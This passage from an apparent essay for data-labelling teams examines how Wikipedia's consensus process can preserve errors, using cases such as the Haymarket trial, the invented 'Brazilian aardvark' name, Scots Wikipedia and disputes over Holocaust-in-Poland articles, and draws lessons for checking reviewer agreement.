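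A better test would keep the early votes the same and change only their order. *Governance in Social Media* (2010) comes close to this in its study of elections for Wikipedia administrators, where editors also vote in public, one after another. It reports that the first few votes predicted the result well, but that for a given mix of early votes for and against, their order mostly made no clear difference. If editors were following the first votes they saw, the order should have mattered.

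Other results also count against strong herding. *Social and Language Influence in Wikipedia Articles for Deletion Debates* (Wang, 2023) found preliminary signs of the opposite behaviour, especially in longer debates, though this may only be because debates get long when people disagree. Outside Wikipedia, *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) detected no herding among academic reviewers.

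Editors may still check less as a discussion goes on, even if they don't copy. In *Endorsement Without New Evidence*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 198,275 votes from 4,003 administrator elections held between 2003 and 2013. They scored the comment beside each vote for signs of independent work, such as specific details and links to a candidate's edits, and for phrases of deference, such as "per nom" (for the nominator's reasons). They then compared each score with the score expected from the vote's direction and the comment's length.

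Later votes came with less evidence and more deference, even after the researchers controlled for differences between voters and between elections. The effect was stronger in close elections than in landslides, which is hard to explain if late voters were joining the winning side. It disappeared once the researchers controlled for how much text was already on the page. The researchers conclude that late voters mostly hold back because they think the relevant points have been made.

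Voters who rely on one another's judgment may be sensible to do so. Administrators elected on thinner comments did no worse afterwards, by measures such as how active they were and whether they later lost the role for misconduct. The scoring program also cannot distinguish a voter who checked everything and agreed from one who checked nothing, because both may write "per nom" (agreeing with the nominator). But a result of 80 to 4 is not evidence that 84 people looked into the matter. A data team that lets reviewers see one another's answers has the same problem, and should record who answered first and who opened the evidence.

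### Politically mixed groups of editors

If disputes bring out evidence, articles written by people who disagree should be better. Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues tested this on English Wikipedia's articles on politics, social issues and science in *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017), the first version of a study they published in 2019.

The researchers estimated each editor's politics from how much text the editor had added to articles about American conservatism and to articles about American liberalism. Scores run from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). A group's polarization is the variance of its members' scores, so it is zero if they all score the same and highest if half score −1 and half score +1. The researchers graded article quality with a program that assigns one of six grades, from "stub" to "featured article", based on an article's content.

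More polarized groups had higher-graded articles in all three subjects, after accounting for each article's length, its number of edits and editors, and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in polarization multiplied the odds of a higher grade by about 18.6 for politics, 2.1 for social issues and 1.9 for science.

A one-unit rise in variance, however, would take a group from complete uniformity to an even split between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04. Going from a uniform group to one with that variance would raise the odds only modestly, by about 12% for politics and 3% for the other two subjects.

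The researchers' explanation is still plausible. On the articles' talk pages, polarized groups argued at greater length, covered a narrower range of topics, cited Wikipedia's policies more often, and had fewer hostile outbursts. *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) similarly describes political division among Serbian Wikipedia's editors as a strength.

There are several reasons for caution:

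- The researchers didn't assign editors to articles. Important or well-sourced subjects may attract both a mixed group and better writing.
- Editing articles about conservatism doesn't make someone a conservative. The researchers surveyed editors to check their measure and got 118 responses, but the comparison with party identification rests on only 28 of them, with a correlation of 0.35.
- The grade is not a measure of accuracy. Most of the featured articles that Bayer checked contained an error.

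The study gives some support to the idea that disagreement improves articles, but it doesn't show that disputed sentences are more often true. It also looked at groups whose members argued with one another, so its findings may not apply to a team that recruits annotators with different politics and takes a majority of their separate votes without having them discuss their views.

### The "Gaza genocide" article

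Some disputes have no correct answer that an expert could look up. In July 2024, after a formal discussion, English Wikipedia renamed an article from a title beginning "Allegations of genocide" to "Gaza genocide". Editors kept arguing over the article's opening, which by autumn 2025 stated as fact that Israel was committing genocide in Gaza.

In November 2025 Jimmy Wales, one of Wikipedia's founders, objected on the article's talk page. He argued that the claim was highly contested, so stating it as fact broke the neutrality policy. In his view, a neutral opening would report that various governments, organisations and legal bodies have made or rejected the accusation. Israel and the United States deny it, and the International Court of Justice had not yet ruled on South Africa's case against Israel.

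Editors who defended the opening replied that they had already weighed the sources at length. A United Nations commission of inquiry had concluded in September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide, and the International Association of Genocide Scholars had reached the same conclusion shortly before. The editors argued that giving governments' denials equal weight with that research would be false balance, which the neutrality policy also forbids. Wales's objection drew publicity because he is a founder, but that did not make it count for more, since a closer is supposed to judge an argument regardless of who makes it.

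Both sides relied on the same policy, Wales on its rule about tone and the editors on its rule about due weight. They disagreed about whose dissent makes a claim seriously contested. The editors have a strong case if scholars and human rights investigators are the relevant experts on genocide, and Wales has one if a court has to decide or if governments' positions count for much. More fact-checking would not settle this disagreement, although a court's judgment or a shift among scholars could change many editors' minds.

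A data team that gave the opening sentence a gold label of "true" or "false" would therefore be taking a side on which authorities count. It can avoid some of this by splitting the item. Any reviewer can check whether and when the commission reached that conclusion, and which governments rejected it. Whether to state the claim or attribute it to someone is a judgment under a particular policy. The team should label it as a judgment, record the policy and the date, and leave it out of any count of factual errors.

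### Sanger's objection to "consensus"

The opening that Wales wanted resembles what "consensus" originally meant on Wikipedia, according to another founder, Larry Sanger. His *End decision-making by "consensus"* says early editors didn't expect to agree on the facts. They were supposed to agree on a text that set out the competing views fairly. Sanger argues that editors now pick one view or a few leading ones, insiders declare that to be the consensus, and the side with more senior editors and administrators usually wins. Calling the result a consensus hides the fact that many people still disagree.

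Sanger wants Wikipedia to drop the term and suggests some replacements for the process. In one, a randomly chosen part of a committee would vote on each dispute, with checks that every member is a single real person. Another would require the two sides to spend at least 24 hours trying to agree on what they disagree about. The second idea seems worth copying regardless of the rest, because many RfCs run into trouble over a badly worded question.

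A reader defended Wikipedia's use of "consensus" in a reply to Sanger, saying that dictionaries define the word as general agreement or even majority will, which fits Wikipedia's current policy quite well. Sanger answered that there is no consensus if there is significant disagreement, whatever the group decides.

The charge about insiders matters more, and the evidence on it is mixed. The charge fits Chinese Wikipedia's deletion debates best. Gao and Ji report that a single administrator made 89.9% of the substantive decisions there in 2023, about 17 closings a day. Over the five years they studied, 25.7% of deletions had no stated reason. The two busiest closers each overruled about 7% of majorities, but one leaned towards deleting articles and the other towards keeping them, so whether an article was deleted could depend on who was active that month. Even so, Gao and Ji found no consistent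 disadvantage for editors who write in the simplified characters of mainland China or for those who use the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong.

On English Wikipedia the power to close is more widely spread. Zhang counted 759 people who had closed RfCs, more than half of whom had closed only one. People can also get rulings changed. Of the 80 formally challenged RfC rulings on a list that two editors maintain by hand, 40% were upheld and 25% were withdrawn, overturned or otherwise changed. Administrators also rarely go against the majority in deletion debates, so they can't often be imposing their own view.

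But the majority may consist of insiders. In Mayfield and Black's data, 1,218 editors, fewer than 1% of those who took part, made half of the contributions to deletion debates. A closer can summarise such a discussion fairly and still report the opinion of a small group. Sanger's criticism is therefore stronger as a warning about who takes part than as an account of closers overruling everyone else.

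### What a ruling certifies

When closers do the job properly, a ruling means that someone with no stake in the outcome has read the arguments and weighed the sources the participants brought. Most training labels come with less assurance than that. The closer also leaves a written reason that the next person can examine and challenge, while a three-to-two vote on how to label a photo of a tree leaves only the count.

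The closer's ruling doesn't establish that the winning sentence is true or that the losing side was persuaded. Some opponents may have given up, and others may never have heard about the discussion. Because supervotes are banned, a closer who knows of a decisive source that nobody mentioned is supposed to join the discussion as a participant and leave the ruling to somebody else. If no one raises the source, the closer can follow every rule and still confirm a mistake.

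A data team can drop that restriction and let the person who settles a disputed label look for new evidence, provided that person records what they find and sends the item back to the original reviewers before the label becomes final. This helps when the reviewers missed a good source, but much less when the published sources are wrong.

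## Errors that came from the sources and the rules

Wikipedia's *Wrongful consensus*, an essay with no official authority, defines a consensus as wrongful if somebody broke a policy or guideline to get it, for example by using sockpuppets or driving opponents away with personal attacks. This section covers cases outside that definition, where editors followed the rules in good faith and still kept something false or unusable. These errors came from the published sources, from the way editors weigh them, or from a shortage of people who knew the subject.

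### The Haymarket trial

On 4 May 1886 someone threw a bomb at police who were breaking up an anarchist rally in Haymarket Square, Chicago. The blast and the gunfire that followed killed at least seven police officers and four civilians. A court convicted eight anarchists of conspiracy, and the state hanged four of them. In 1893 a new governor of Illinois pardoned the three who were still alive and criticised the trial.

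In 2009 Wikipedia's article said that the prosecution "did not offer evidence connecting any of the defendants with the bombing". Timothy Messer-Kruse, a labour historian at Bowling Green State University in Ohio, had been teaching from a textbook with nearly the same wording in 2001 when a student asked what the court had talked about for six weeks if there was no evidence. Messer-Kruse couldn't answer, so he read the transcript.

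He said on NPR's *Truth And The World Of Wikipedia Gatekeepers* (2012) that the court had heard 118 witnesses and chemical evidence. In WNYC Studios' *Professor Versus Wikipedia*, he said some witnesses testified that they had helped one of the defendants assemble bombs on the day of the attack. He acknowledges that a modern court might not find this enough to convict anyone, but Wikipedia's sentence was still false because it said there was no evidence.

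Messer-Kruse deleted the sentence, and within minutes another editor put it back. Skomorokh (2012), in *Scholars and spin doctors contend with the emergent wikiorder*, a report for The Signpost, writes that editors first told Messer-Kruse his change had no source. When he pointed to the trial records, they objected that these were primary sources, meaning the raw documents of the time. Editors prefer secondary sources, such as history books, in which somebody qualified has already interpreted the documents. He waited until his own book came out in 2011 and tried again, but editors said that the book was a minority view and that he was giving it undue weight.

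As one editor explained the rule, if every historian but one wrote that the sky was green in 1888, Wikipedia would have to report that most historians say it was green and one says it was blue.

*The Haymarket Bomb* (Messer-Kruse, Dunn and colleagues, 2005) reassessed the evidence in an academic journal four years before Messer-Kruse's first edit. In a passage that The Dish's *Wikipedia Is Not Truth* (2012) quotes, he says he cited one of his peer-reviewed articles along with testimony that the Library of Congress had put online. One article, and later one book, contradicted decades of histories that called the trial a travesty.

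Editors judging how much weight a view is due don't normally ask how each historian came to hold it. Messer-Kruse argues that earlier historians had followed the accounts of the defendants' own supporters instead of reading the trial record. If that is right, the many books that repeat the claim contain little more evidence than the pamphlets where it began.

He made the point with a story about the statistician Francis Galton, who found that the average of many people's guesses at the weight of an ox came very close to the true weight. Those people could all see the ox, but with the Haymarket trial, he told NPR's *Wikipedia Policies Limit Editing Haymarket Bombing* (2012), "the ox died 125 years ago".

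In February 2012 Messer-Kruse described all this in an essay for The Chronicle of Higher Education, a newspaper for academics. Editors revised the article substantially over the next couple of weeks. An index of the article's talk page lists about 18 replies in an earlier thread, "No Evidence", and about 40 in a later one, "Improving the article". A historian's account in Seton Hall University's *Does Wikipedia Tell the Truth?* also says that serious discussion began only after the essay. The false sentence counts as an entrenched error because it lasted more than two years after an expert first challenged it. It took national publicity to get it changed, and Messer-Kruse doubted that everybody could lobby Wikipedia from outside like that.

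By November 2012 the reworded opening of Wikipedia's *Haymarket affair* article said that "the prosecution produced no evidence the defendants had thrown the bomb". That is true, but the prosecutors had accused the defendants of conspiracy, not of throwing the bomb. A reader in a hurry would probably still come away with the old claim.

Some editors dispute Messer-Kruse's account. In comments under Skomorokh's report, one said he had tried to cite a blog. Another said he made only about a dozen edits in 2009 and a dozen in 2011, and gave up too easily. A third had trouble matching his account to the edit history. A fourth defended him, pointing to an edit in which he removed a claim that most of the police deaths came from friendly fire. This editor said no published source supported the claim, and blamed the revert on someone who treated the article as private property. If this editor is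 right, the rules did not cause all of the trouble.

### Why editors follow the majority of sources

Steven Walling, who worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, told NPR that Wikipedia does not rely on what individuals say "just based on their own credibility". Andrew Lih, who wrote a history of the site, argued that volunteers are not historians, so they shouldn't pretend they can judge trial documents. He said scholars like Messer-Kruse should do that, and other scholars should then have time to respond. When Walling and Lih spoke in February 2012, Messer-Kruse's book had been out for about six months.

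The rule makes more sense when applied to a less qualified stranger. Wikipedia's *Editors will sometimes be wrong*, another unofficial essay, borrows a joke about "Randy in Boise", who has heard that sword-wielding skeletons fought in the Peloponnesian War and wants the article to say so. Very few editors could argue with Randy about ancient Greek sources, but any editor can check whether historians of Greece mention skeletons.

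To an editor who doesn't know the subject, Messer-Kruse and Randy look similar, because each is a confident newcomer who says the books are wrong. If editors accepted one on his word, they would have to accept the other.

Historians' reaction to Messer-Kruse's work gives Lih's argument some support. LAWCHA's *Haymarket on Trial* (2012) introduced a round-table of critiques of the book in a labour history journal. The conservative magazine National Review praised his books as a blow against left-wing historians, and Palmer, one of the historians under attack, responded in *Some Thoughts on Retrying the Haymarket Martyrs* (2013). A critical review on the Marxists Internet Archive, also called *The Trial of the Haymarket Anarchists*, accuses Messer-Kruse of misrepresenting earlier scholars. Messer-Kruse had written that the historian Paul Avrich made only a "brief reference" to the bombs found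 in one defendant's home. The reviewer replies that Avrich's book has a 17-page chapter on the anarchists and dynamite. If editors had rewritten the whole article to match Messer-Kruse's account in 2009, they would have presented one side of an ongoing dispute as settled.

But they didn't need to go that far. Whether the trial was fair is a question of historical judgment, so it is reasonable to follow the balance of expert opinion there. To check whether the prosecution offered any evidence, though, an editor with no training could have opened the transcript and found witnesses testifying about bombs.

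The editors also seem to have applied the rule more strictly than it is written. Due weight allows an article to mention a minority view that a specialist has published. In the green sky example, the article still mentions the historian who says it was blue. Walling told NPR that when sources seriously disagree, an article should describe the debate. One editor who commented on Skomorokh's report thought this article was long enough to include the new research.

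The rules also delay corrections. Messer-Kruse said that a historian with better evidence can change the minds of a whole conference audience in one session, while Wikipedia's editors wait for those people to publish. He had already written entries for academic encyclopedias that included his findings. The delay does no harm when a newcomer is uninformed, like Randy, but editors can't always tell in advance which newcomers have better evidence.

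*Editors will sometimes be wrong* advises anyone facing a mistaken local group to take the matter to the wider community. That works if the local group has misapplied the policy. It would have done little about errors in the histories themselves, because the wider community would have consulted the same books.

### The coati's invented name

At least the histories of Haymarket existed before Wikipedia. In circular citation, the source exists only because of the article it supports. The coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, went through the whole loop:

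1. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited the coati's article to say that the animal was also known as the "Brazilian aardvark". Breves had mistaken coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil and made the name up as a private joke. The edit had no source, and nobody removed it.
2. About a year later Breves searched for the phrase and found it on hundreds of websites.
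3. On 21 June 2010 three British newspapers, The Independent, the Daily Express and Metro, used the name in stories about exotic animals living wild in Britain.
4. An editor added a citation to the Wikipedia article. It pointed to a newspaper article that had repeated the name without checking it.
5. In May 2014 the journalist Eric Randall told the story in The New Yorker, and an editor removed the name. It had been there for almost six years.

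Until the fourth step, any editor could have deleted the name for lack of a source. After it, the sentence appeared to meet the verifiability policy, and an editor who doubted it would have had to explain what was wrong with a newspaper as a source. Editors aren't allowed to cite publications that rely on Wikipedia, but journalists don't usually say where they looked up an animal's other name. Counting newspapers wouldn't have helped either, because three of them printed stories on the same subject on the same day and probably worked from the same material.

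Academic publishers missed it too. A chapter in a 2014 Cambridge University Press book calls the coati "the Brazilian aardvark" while discussing the French naturalist Buffon. In the passage it quotes, Buffon complains that naturalists had copied one another's mistake about how many toes the animal has.

The name has since spread. Wiktionary's *Brazilian aardvark* entry quotes several uses, including a 2013 headline from a Buckinghamshire newspaper about an escaped coati. An annotator asked whether people use this name for coatis would have been right to say "no" in July 2008 but could defend saying "yes" now. Unlike most claims, a claim about what people call something can become true if enough people repeat it.

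Until March 2015, Wikipedia had an article on Jar'Edo Wens, a supposed Aboriginal Australian deity that somebody had made up. Kumar and colleagues report that by the time the hoax was discovered, the name had inspired a character in a science fiction novel, and at least one nonfiction book had listed Jar'Edo Wens as a real god. They don't say whether anybody went on to cite that book in the article. An editor who did would have been citing a published book, and only someone who knew the religion, or who checked whether the book came out after the article, would have had a reason to object.

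Few hoaxes spread that widely. Kumar and colleagues used five months of Wikipedia's server logs to see which links readers had followed to reach hoax articles. Counting links from search engines, most hoaxes had at most one such link, and 7% had five or more. But those figures cover only hoax articles, and a false phrase inside a genuine article, like the coati's name, is much harder to count.

### Scots Wikipedia

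Scots is a close relative of English that people speak in the Scottish Lowlands, and it has had its own Wikipedia since 2005. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that an American teenager who couldn't speak Scots had written a large part of it. The teenager had taken articles from the English Wikipedia and replaced the words one by one, apparently using an online dictionary, while keeping the English grammar. An example in Mental Floss describes a village as "larger than a hamlet but smawer than a toun".

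Press reports at the time put the number of articles at 20,000 to 23,000, and the higher figure was about a third of the site. National Geographic's *Can TikTok resurrect Scots?* says half of the site. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2020) says the work went on for seven years, while Scots Language Centre's *The Big Wiki Rewrite* (2020) dates it from about 2008 to 2018. But the Centre also says the editor started at 12 and was 19 in August 2020, which fits seven years better than its own dates.

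The rules allowed anyone who knew Scots to rewrite an article or open a discussion, but hardly anyone on Scots Wikipedia did know it. According to The Signpost, any real Scots-speaking community had left the site by 2012. Mental Floss puts the total number of administrators and editors at 10 to 20. The few people who monitored the site weren't native speakers, and the articles looked enough like Scots to them. The editor had been fairly open about having limited Scots, claiming a level of only 2 out of 5 on a user page, and 3 at another time, though The Signpost put it closer to 1.

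The Scots Language Centre says Scots speakers had been pointing out for years that something was wrong, and in 2014 a writer for Slate compared the site's prose to a transcript of someone speaking English with a Scottish accent. These complaints were made outside the site and didn't become edits or formal objections, so thousands of articles had presumed consensus although nobody able to judge them had read them.

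The verifiability policy couldn't help much, because it doesn't cover whether a sentence is in the right language. A word-for-word translation of a good English article could have every fact right and still be worthless as an example of Scots. A developer training a model on Scots needs real examples of the language. The Signpost wrote that the articles had "likely poisoned" the data for translation systems. It gave no measurements, but the worry is reasonable, since there is far less Scots than English online to outweigh bad text. Machine translation now lets one person produce such text much faster.

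After the Reddit post, volunteers opened a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, the site where they coordinate across language editions. The most popular short-term plan was for a program to undo affected articles in bulk. More than 100 people, many of them Scots speakers, offered to help rewrite the rest. The Signpost found bad Scots in articles the teenager had never edited, so the problem went beyond one person. Scots Wikipedia shrank from about 55,000 articles in 2018 to about 40,000 in 2021, and in late 2026 it had about 34,000 articles and three administrators.

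### Tests for errors that reviewers share

Adding reviewers provides very little new evidence if they all check answers the same way. Suppose a company has five people check a history quiz answer that says the Haymarket prosecutors offered no evidence. All five look it up in the textbook that Messer-Kruse taught from and mark it correct, so their perfect agreement rests on one textbook. If they had used a search engine in 2011 to check whether a coati is a "Brazilian aardvark", they would have found hundreds of pages saying so, all of which may go back to one teenager's edit.

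To catch circular citation, a checker can find the edit that introduced a claim and then look for a source published before that edit. "Brazilian aardvark" fails this test because no earlier use has turned up online. The older source has to come from outside Wikipedia, because Kumar and colleagues found that when other Wikipedia articles mentioned a hoax before its own article existed, the mention had often been added shortly beforehand by someone who wasn't logged in and may well have been the hoaxer. True claims can also fail the test, since recent events may have no older source and some facts are only in books that nobody has scanned. A claim that fails therefore needs a closer look before anyone deletes it.

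The Haymarket sentence would pass the date test, since historians were making the claim long before Wikipedia existed. It helps more to ask where each source got its information and to count separate origins instead of publications. If the claim is about what a document contains, someone should open the document. A transcript can establish that a witness testified, but not that the witness told the truth. *Chicago Anarchists on Trial*, a Chicago Historical Society collection of Haymarket documents, also warns that the surviving evidence from such events is often "random and incomplete".

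A team's written guideline can also lead its reviewers to make the same mistake. If the guideline says to mark every reply containing medical advice as unsafe, reviewers who follow it carefully will all wrongly reject a reply that recommends drinking water on a hot day. To find this sort of error, the team can give a sample of items the reviewers agreed on unanimously to an expert who hasn't seen the guideline. If the expert keeps disagreeing with the reviewers about the same kind of item, the team should suspect the guideline first.

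For errors like those on Scots Wikipedia, a simpler check is to count how many qualified people have read each item. The team building the dataset should record "nobody qualified has looked" separately from "accepted", and it shouldn't rely on reviewers' ratings of their own ability. It can test reviewers by mixing a few passages of fake Scots into the work and seeing who objects. For a language with as many regional varieties as Scots, the team should ask speakers from more than one area, so that it doesn't reject good Aberdeenshire writing because a reviewer from Ayrshire finds it odd.

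It also helps to sample each large contributor's work separately, but a simple random sample would have been enough here. If a third of the articles were bad, the chance that ten picked at random would all be good is under 2%, so one fluent speaker could probably have found the problem in an afternoon.

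## Errors kept in place by a group of editors

The coati's invented name and the fake Scots lasted because hardly anyone challenged them. Other errors last because experienced editors keep undoing the corrections. Two historians accuse about a dozen editors of doing this to English Wikipedia's articles on the Holocaust in Poland. On Croatian Wikipedia, a small group went further and controlled the site's administration for about a decade. Researchers call this governance capture, in which a few people use their control of a project's rules and administrators to decide its content.

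### How a few people can look like a consensus

English Wikipedia has thousands of active editors, but a discussion on a single page may draw only a handful. Its consensus is then the view of whoever turned up. Ten people who watch the same pages can outnumber everybody else there, and they break no rule if each of them came independently and means what they say. Several things work in their favour:

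- Reverting an edit takes seconds, while writing a sourced paragraph can take hours. Since a deadlock usually preserves the old wording, its defenders only have to keep the argument going until the other side gives up.
- Few passers-by can judge a specialist history journal. If four regulars vouch for it and two object, an outsider sees experts who disagree.
- Administrators can punish rudeness without knowing anything about the subject. An editor who is right about the history but loses their temper may be the one who gets blocked.
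- An administrator can block opponents or lock a page.
- One person with several accounts can supply several votes.

### The Holocaust in Poland

During the German occupation, some Poles risked their lives to hide Jews, and others betrayed, robbed or killed them. Historians in Poland and elsewhere have documented much more of the violence since 2000, when Jan Gross published a book about the Jedwabne massacre of 1941, in which Poles murdered their Jewish neighbours. Polish nationalists reject much of this research as an attack on the country's good name.

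In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, Grabowski and Klein (2023) argue that a group of editors wrote the nationalist version into Wikipedia. They compared 25 articles with published scholarship and read nearly 300 pages where editors argue, ask for help or report one another. They also interviewed editors and used Wikipedia's tools to count each editor's contributions.

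They report four distortions. The articles treated Polish and Jewish suffering as equal; played down Polish antisemitism while exaggerating how many Poles rescued Jews; repeated antisemitic stereotypes, such as the claim that most Jews supported Communism and betrayed Poland; and overstated Jewish collaboration with the Nazis. The table lists some claims that were in the articles in 2022.

| Claim in a Wikipedia article | Grabowski and Klein's objection |
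|---|---|
| 3 million non-Jewish Poles died in the war | Recent estimates are closer to 2 million |
| The Germans executed thousands of Poles solely for saving Jews | Research from the 1980s and 1990s found about 800, and later work found fewer |
| The courier Jan Karski carried Witold Pilecki's report on the Holocaust abroad | Karski left Poland in autumn 1942, and Pilecki wrote the report in summer 1943 |
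| Polish police had to serve the Germans under penalty of death | The Germans punished refusal severely, but there is no documented execution for it |

Anyone could have caught the third error by comparing two dates. The others need a reader who knows the research.

Grabowski and Klein name 11 accounts, some no longer active, and calculate that together they wrote 67% of the text of "History of the Jews in Poland". That figure shows how much influence the editors had, but not who wrote the false sentences. For example, according to Grabowski and Klein's own footnotes, an editor who isn't on their list first added the claim about thousands of executions in 2008, and someone without an account put it in the article's opening in 2009.

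The 25 articles aren't a random sample, so nobody can work out an error rate from them. Grabowski is also a party to the wider argument, since he was sued in Poland over historical work. But the essay is peer-reviewed and links to the edits it describes, so readers can check them.

### The Warsaw concentration camp

Nazi Germany ran a concentration camp in Warsaw. On 25 August 2004 the editor Halibutt started an article about it, which said the camp had gas chambers in a railway tunnel and the Germans had killed some 200,000 people there. On 17 December 2005 another editor added that the victims were "mostly Gentile Poles". These claims were false, but editors kept expanding the story for more than 13 years.

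The editor K.e.coffman began correcting the article on 6 May 2019. Between 27 August and 5 September, another editor, Icewhiz, deleted what was left and wrote a new version. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported the case in early October and called it Wikipedia's longest hoax. The false claim had lasted 15 years, three times as long as the Bicholim conflict hoax.

"Hoax" may be the wrong word, because the edits show what Halibutt wrote but not whether Halibutt, who has since died, knew it was false. Grabowski and Klein don't describe anyone trying and failing to correct the death toll before 2019. So the article shows that a shocking claim can go unchecked for years, but it is weaker evidence that a group protected the claim.

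### Corrections that editors undid

The article on Stawiski, a small Polish town, is better evidence. In 2011 an editor called Poeticbent added a statement that Jewish militia had deported Poles from the town, and cited an essay that doesn't say so. Editors tried to change the passage in 2013 and 2015, and Poeticbent reverted both attempts. Icewhiz corrected it in March 2018. Three months later GizzyCatBella, another of the accounts that Grabowski and Klein name, restored the old version, calling it more "sourced and stable".

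Icewhiz reported GizzyCatBella. An administrator, Sandstein, read the cited essay, found that it did not support the claim, and the next day banned GizzyCatBella from the topic. Others on the list had argued against any penalty. The error, a plain failed verification, had been entrenched for seven years and ended within two days of somebody with authority checking the source.

"Mark Paul" is a pseudonym on long online essays about Polish–Jewish relations. Grabowski and Klein describe the essays as full of antisemitic stereotypes, but some of the accounts on the list defended them as well documented. Enough other editors joined an RfC to outvote those accounts. It ended in July 2018 with a ruling not to use Mark Paul as a source, but editors found ways around it.

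In February 2019 an editor called Tatzref added a paragraph saying that Jewish survivors had reclaimed their property quickly and easily after the war. It closely paraphrased a Mark Paul essay without naming it. The next two days went like this:

1. Icewhiz removed the paragraph.
2. Piotrus, one of the longest-serving editors on the list, put it back and wrote, "I don't see any red flags in this."
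3. An editor called Yaniv removed it again as "antisemitic vandalism".
4. Volunteer Marek, also on the list, restored it and said that Yaniv's phrase was a personal attack on other editors.
5. An administrator blocked Yaniv.

Icewhiz later replaced the paragraph with one based on scholarship, but three administrators dismissed a complaint about Tatzref as a content dispute. The RfC had ruled out an author's name, but the author's claims came back without it. A data team that bans a bad source can likewise miss that source's claims if it searches its data only for the name.

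In August 2021 the editor François Robere proposed adding three sentences about a new Polish law that made it harder for survivors to recover property. Eighteen editors took part in the request for comment, and 11 opposed the addition. Grabowski and Klein identify seven of those 11, six from their list and one who had worked with some of them before. Without those seven, four editors would have opposed it and up to seven would have supported it.

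The seven editors may have agreed without coordinating, and whether a 2021 law belongs in an article about the Holocaust is partly subjective. But there was some history of coordination. In 2009 somebody leaked emails from a private mailing list whose members had backed one another in disputes over Eastern Europe. Piotrus lost administrator status over it, and both Piotrus and Volunteer Marek were temporarily banned from the topic. In 2021 editors caught Piotrus inviting people from Polish Wikipedia to vote in an English dispute.

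Several of the group's opponents gave up, and each withdrawal made the next vote easier for the group to win. Ealdgyth stopped watching all the articles in the area except the main one on the Holocaust. Buidhe quit editing Polish–Jewish history as "a waste of time", and Ermenrich and SlimVirgin also stepped back. Grabowski and Klein don't compare these losses with how many editors leave other heated topics, so it isn't clear how unusual they were.

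### Why administrators rarely stepped in

Wikipedia tells administrators to judge how editors behave and to leave the content of articles to discussion, because otherwise an administrator could win any argument by blocking opponents. Misrepresenting a source is bad behaviour, but an administrator can recognise it only by reading the source, and in this area that often meant hours of reading Polish history books. One administrator turned down a complaint because it "requires way too much digging".

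The Arbitration Committee had the same difficulty when Icewhiz brought it a case in 2019. Only six arbitrators took part, and they were busy with another case. One of the two arbitrators who drafted the decision had said it was hard to judge cases that depend on sources in an unfamiliar subject. A strict word limit forced Icewhiz to condense complicated evidence into notes that an outsider could hardly follow.

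The committee banned Icewhiz and Volunteer Marek from the topic. It penalised Volunteer Marek for hostile behaviour, not for the disputed content, and lifted that ban after 14 months. Icewhiz was later banned from the whole site for allegedly harassing editors elsewhere, and came back under other names, so not all the extra accounts were on one side. The committee did tighten the rules on sources, requiring academic ones for articles on antisemitism in Poland.

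Enforcing that rule was harder. In January 2021, Volunteer Marek restored several non-academic sources to "The Holocaust in Poland", including work by Mark Paul, and Buidhe reported it. Five of the six administrators who voted on the complaint rejected it, mainly because they thought Buidhe should have discussed the matter more with Volunteer Marek first. Buidhe received a warning.

### The accused editors' replies

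Piotrus is Piotr Konieczny, a sociologist who also publishes research on Wikipedia. He and Volunteer Marek both responded to the essay by pointing to errors and omissions. Nathan TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer wrote *"Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the Holocaust" in Poland*, an early 2023 issue of the Wikimedia research newsletter, in which TeBlunthuis reviewed the essay and Konieczny reviewed an unrelated paper.

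TeBlunthuis accepted some of the objections. Grabowski and Klein had compared how often Wikipedia cites certain historians with how often scholars cite them. They had undercounted the scholarly citations of Richard Lukas, an author they consider unreliable. Klein published corrected figures, which TeBlunthuis said still supported the conclusion. TeBlunthuis also thought Grabowski and Klein had read the editors' actions unsympathetically and overlooked a lot of good work, including edits that removed distortions.

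Even so, TeBlunthuis judged the possible errors minor compared with the evidence that the group had helped the distortions become established. The review also criticised the dispute process itself. Administrators will act on conduct but not on content, so an editor can win or prolong a dispute over history by turning it into a series of narrow complaints about behaviour.

Readers of the newsletter then argued about Lukas. Andreas (JN466) pointed out that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum lists Lukas's books as further reading, so Wikipedia could hardly treat them as unfit to cite. Levivich answered that a bibliography is not a recommendation, and that the same list includes a book by Ewa Kurek, who later claimed that COVID was a plot to replace Western culture with Jewish culture. Andreas replied that Kurek's book was from 1997, long before she made that claim, and they never settled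 the dispute. Editors usually rate an author or publisher as a whole, but an author's books can vary in quality.

### What the Arbitration Committee decided in 2023

The essay appeared on 9 February 2023, and the committee accepted a case on 13 March, as Bri and Cuerden (2023) reported in *"World War II and the history of Jews in Poland" approaches conclusion*. All Israel News reported that the committee took up the case without waiting for a referral. According to The Signpost (2023), the case covered "the conduct of named parties" in the topic area, so the accuracy of the articles was outside its scope.

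The committee announced its decision on 20 May, according to South African Jewish Report's *Wikipedia disciplines editors but avoids underlying dispute*. The Signpost's *Arbitration report* (2023) says the committee banned Volunteer Marek, My very best wishes and François Robere from the topic and ordered some editors to stay away from one another. Grabowski and Klein had praised François Robere, among others, for resisting the group. The committee banned nobody from the whole site in its final decision.

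It also extended the stricter approach to sources to all Polish history during the war and to the history of Jews in Poland. Editors working on these topics now need consensus to use a disputed source that isn't a peer-reviewed article or similar scholarship.

The Signpost reported that during the case, the committee blocked GizzyCatBella as a second account of Jacurek, an editor administrators had blocked in 2011. Grabowski and Klein had listed the two as separate people. GizzyCatBella had voted in the 2021 RfC on the property law, so at least one of the 11 votes against should not have counted.

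JTA, a Jewish news agency, reported that the committee took no position on the underlying dispute about Polish antisemitism and complicity with the Nazis. In Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia's Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*, Klein complained that the ruling ignored the falsified history and allowed the banned editors to appeal after 12 months.

Klein has a point, since no Wikipedia body was responsible for checking and correcting the 25 articles. But the arbitrators are not historians, and some of them had misjudged the evidence in 2019. If they had ruled on what happened in Poland, they could have made a mistake official. The rule on sources was probably the most useful thing they could do without judging the history themselves, provided administrators enforce it.

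### Croatian Wikipedia

The accused editors on English Wikipedia had to persuade administrators, or at least tire them out, while the group on Croatian Wikipedia held the administrators' posts itself.

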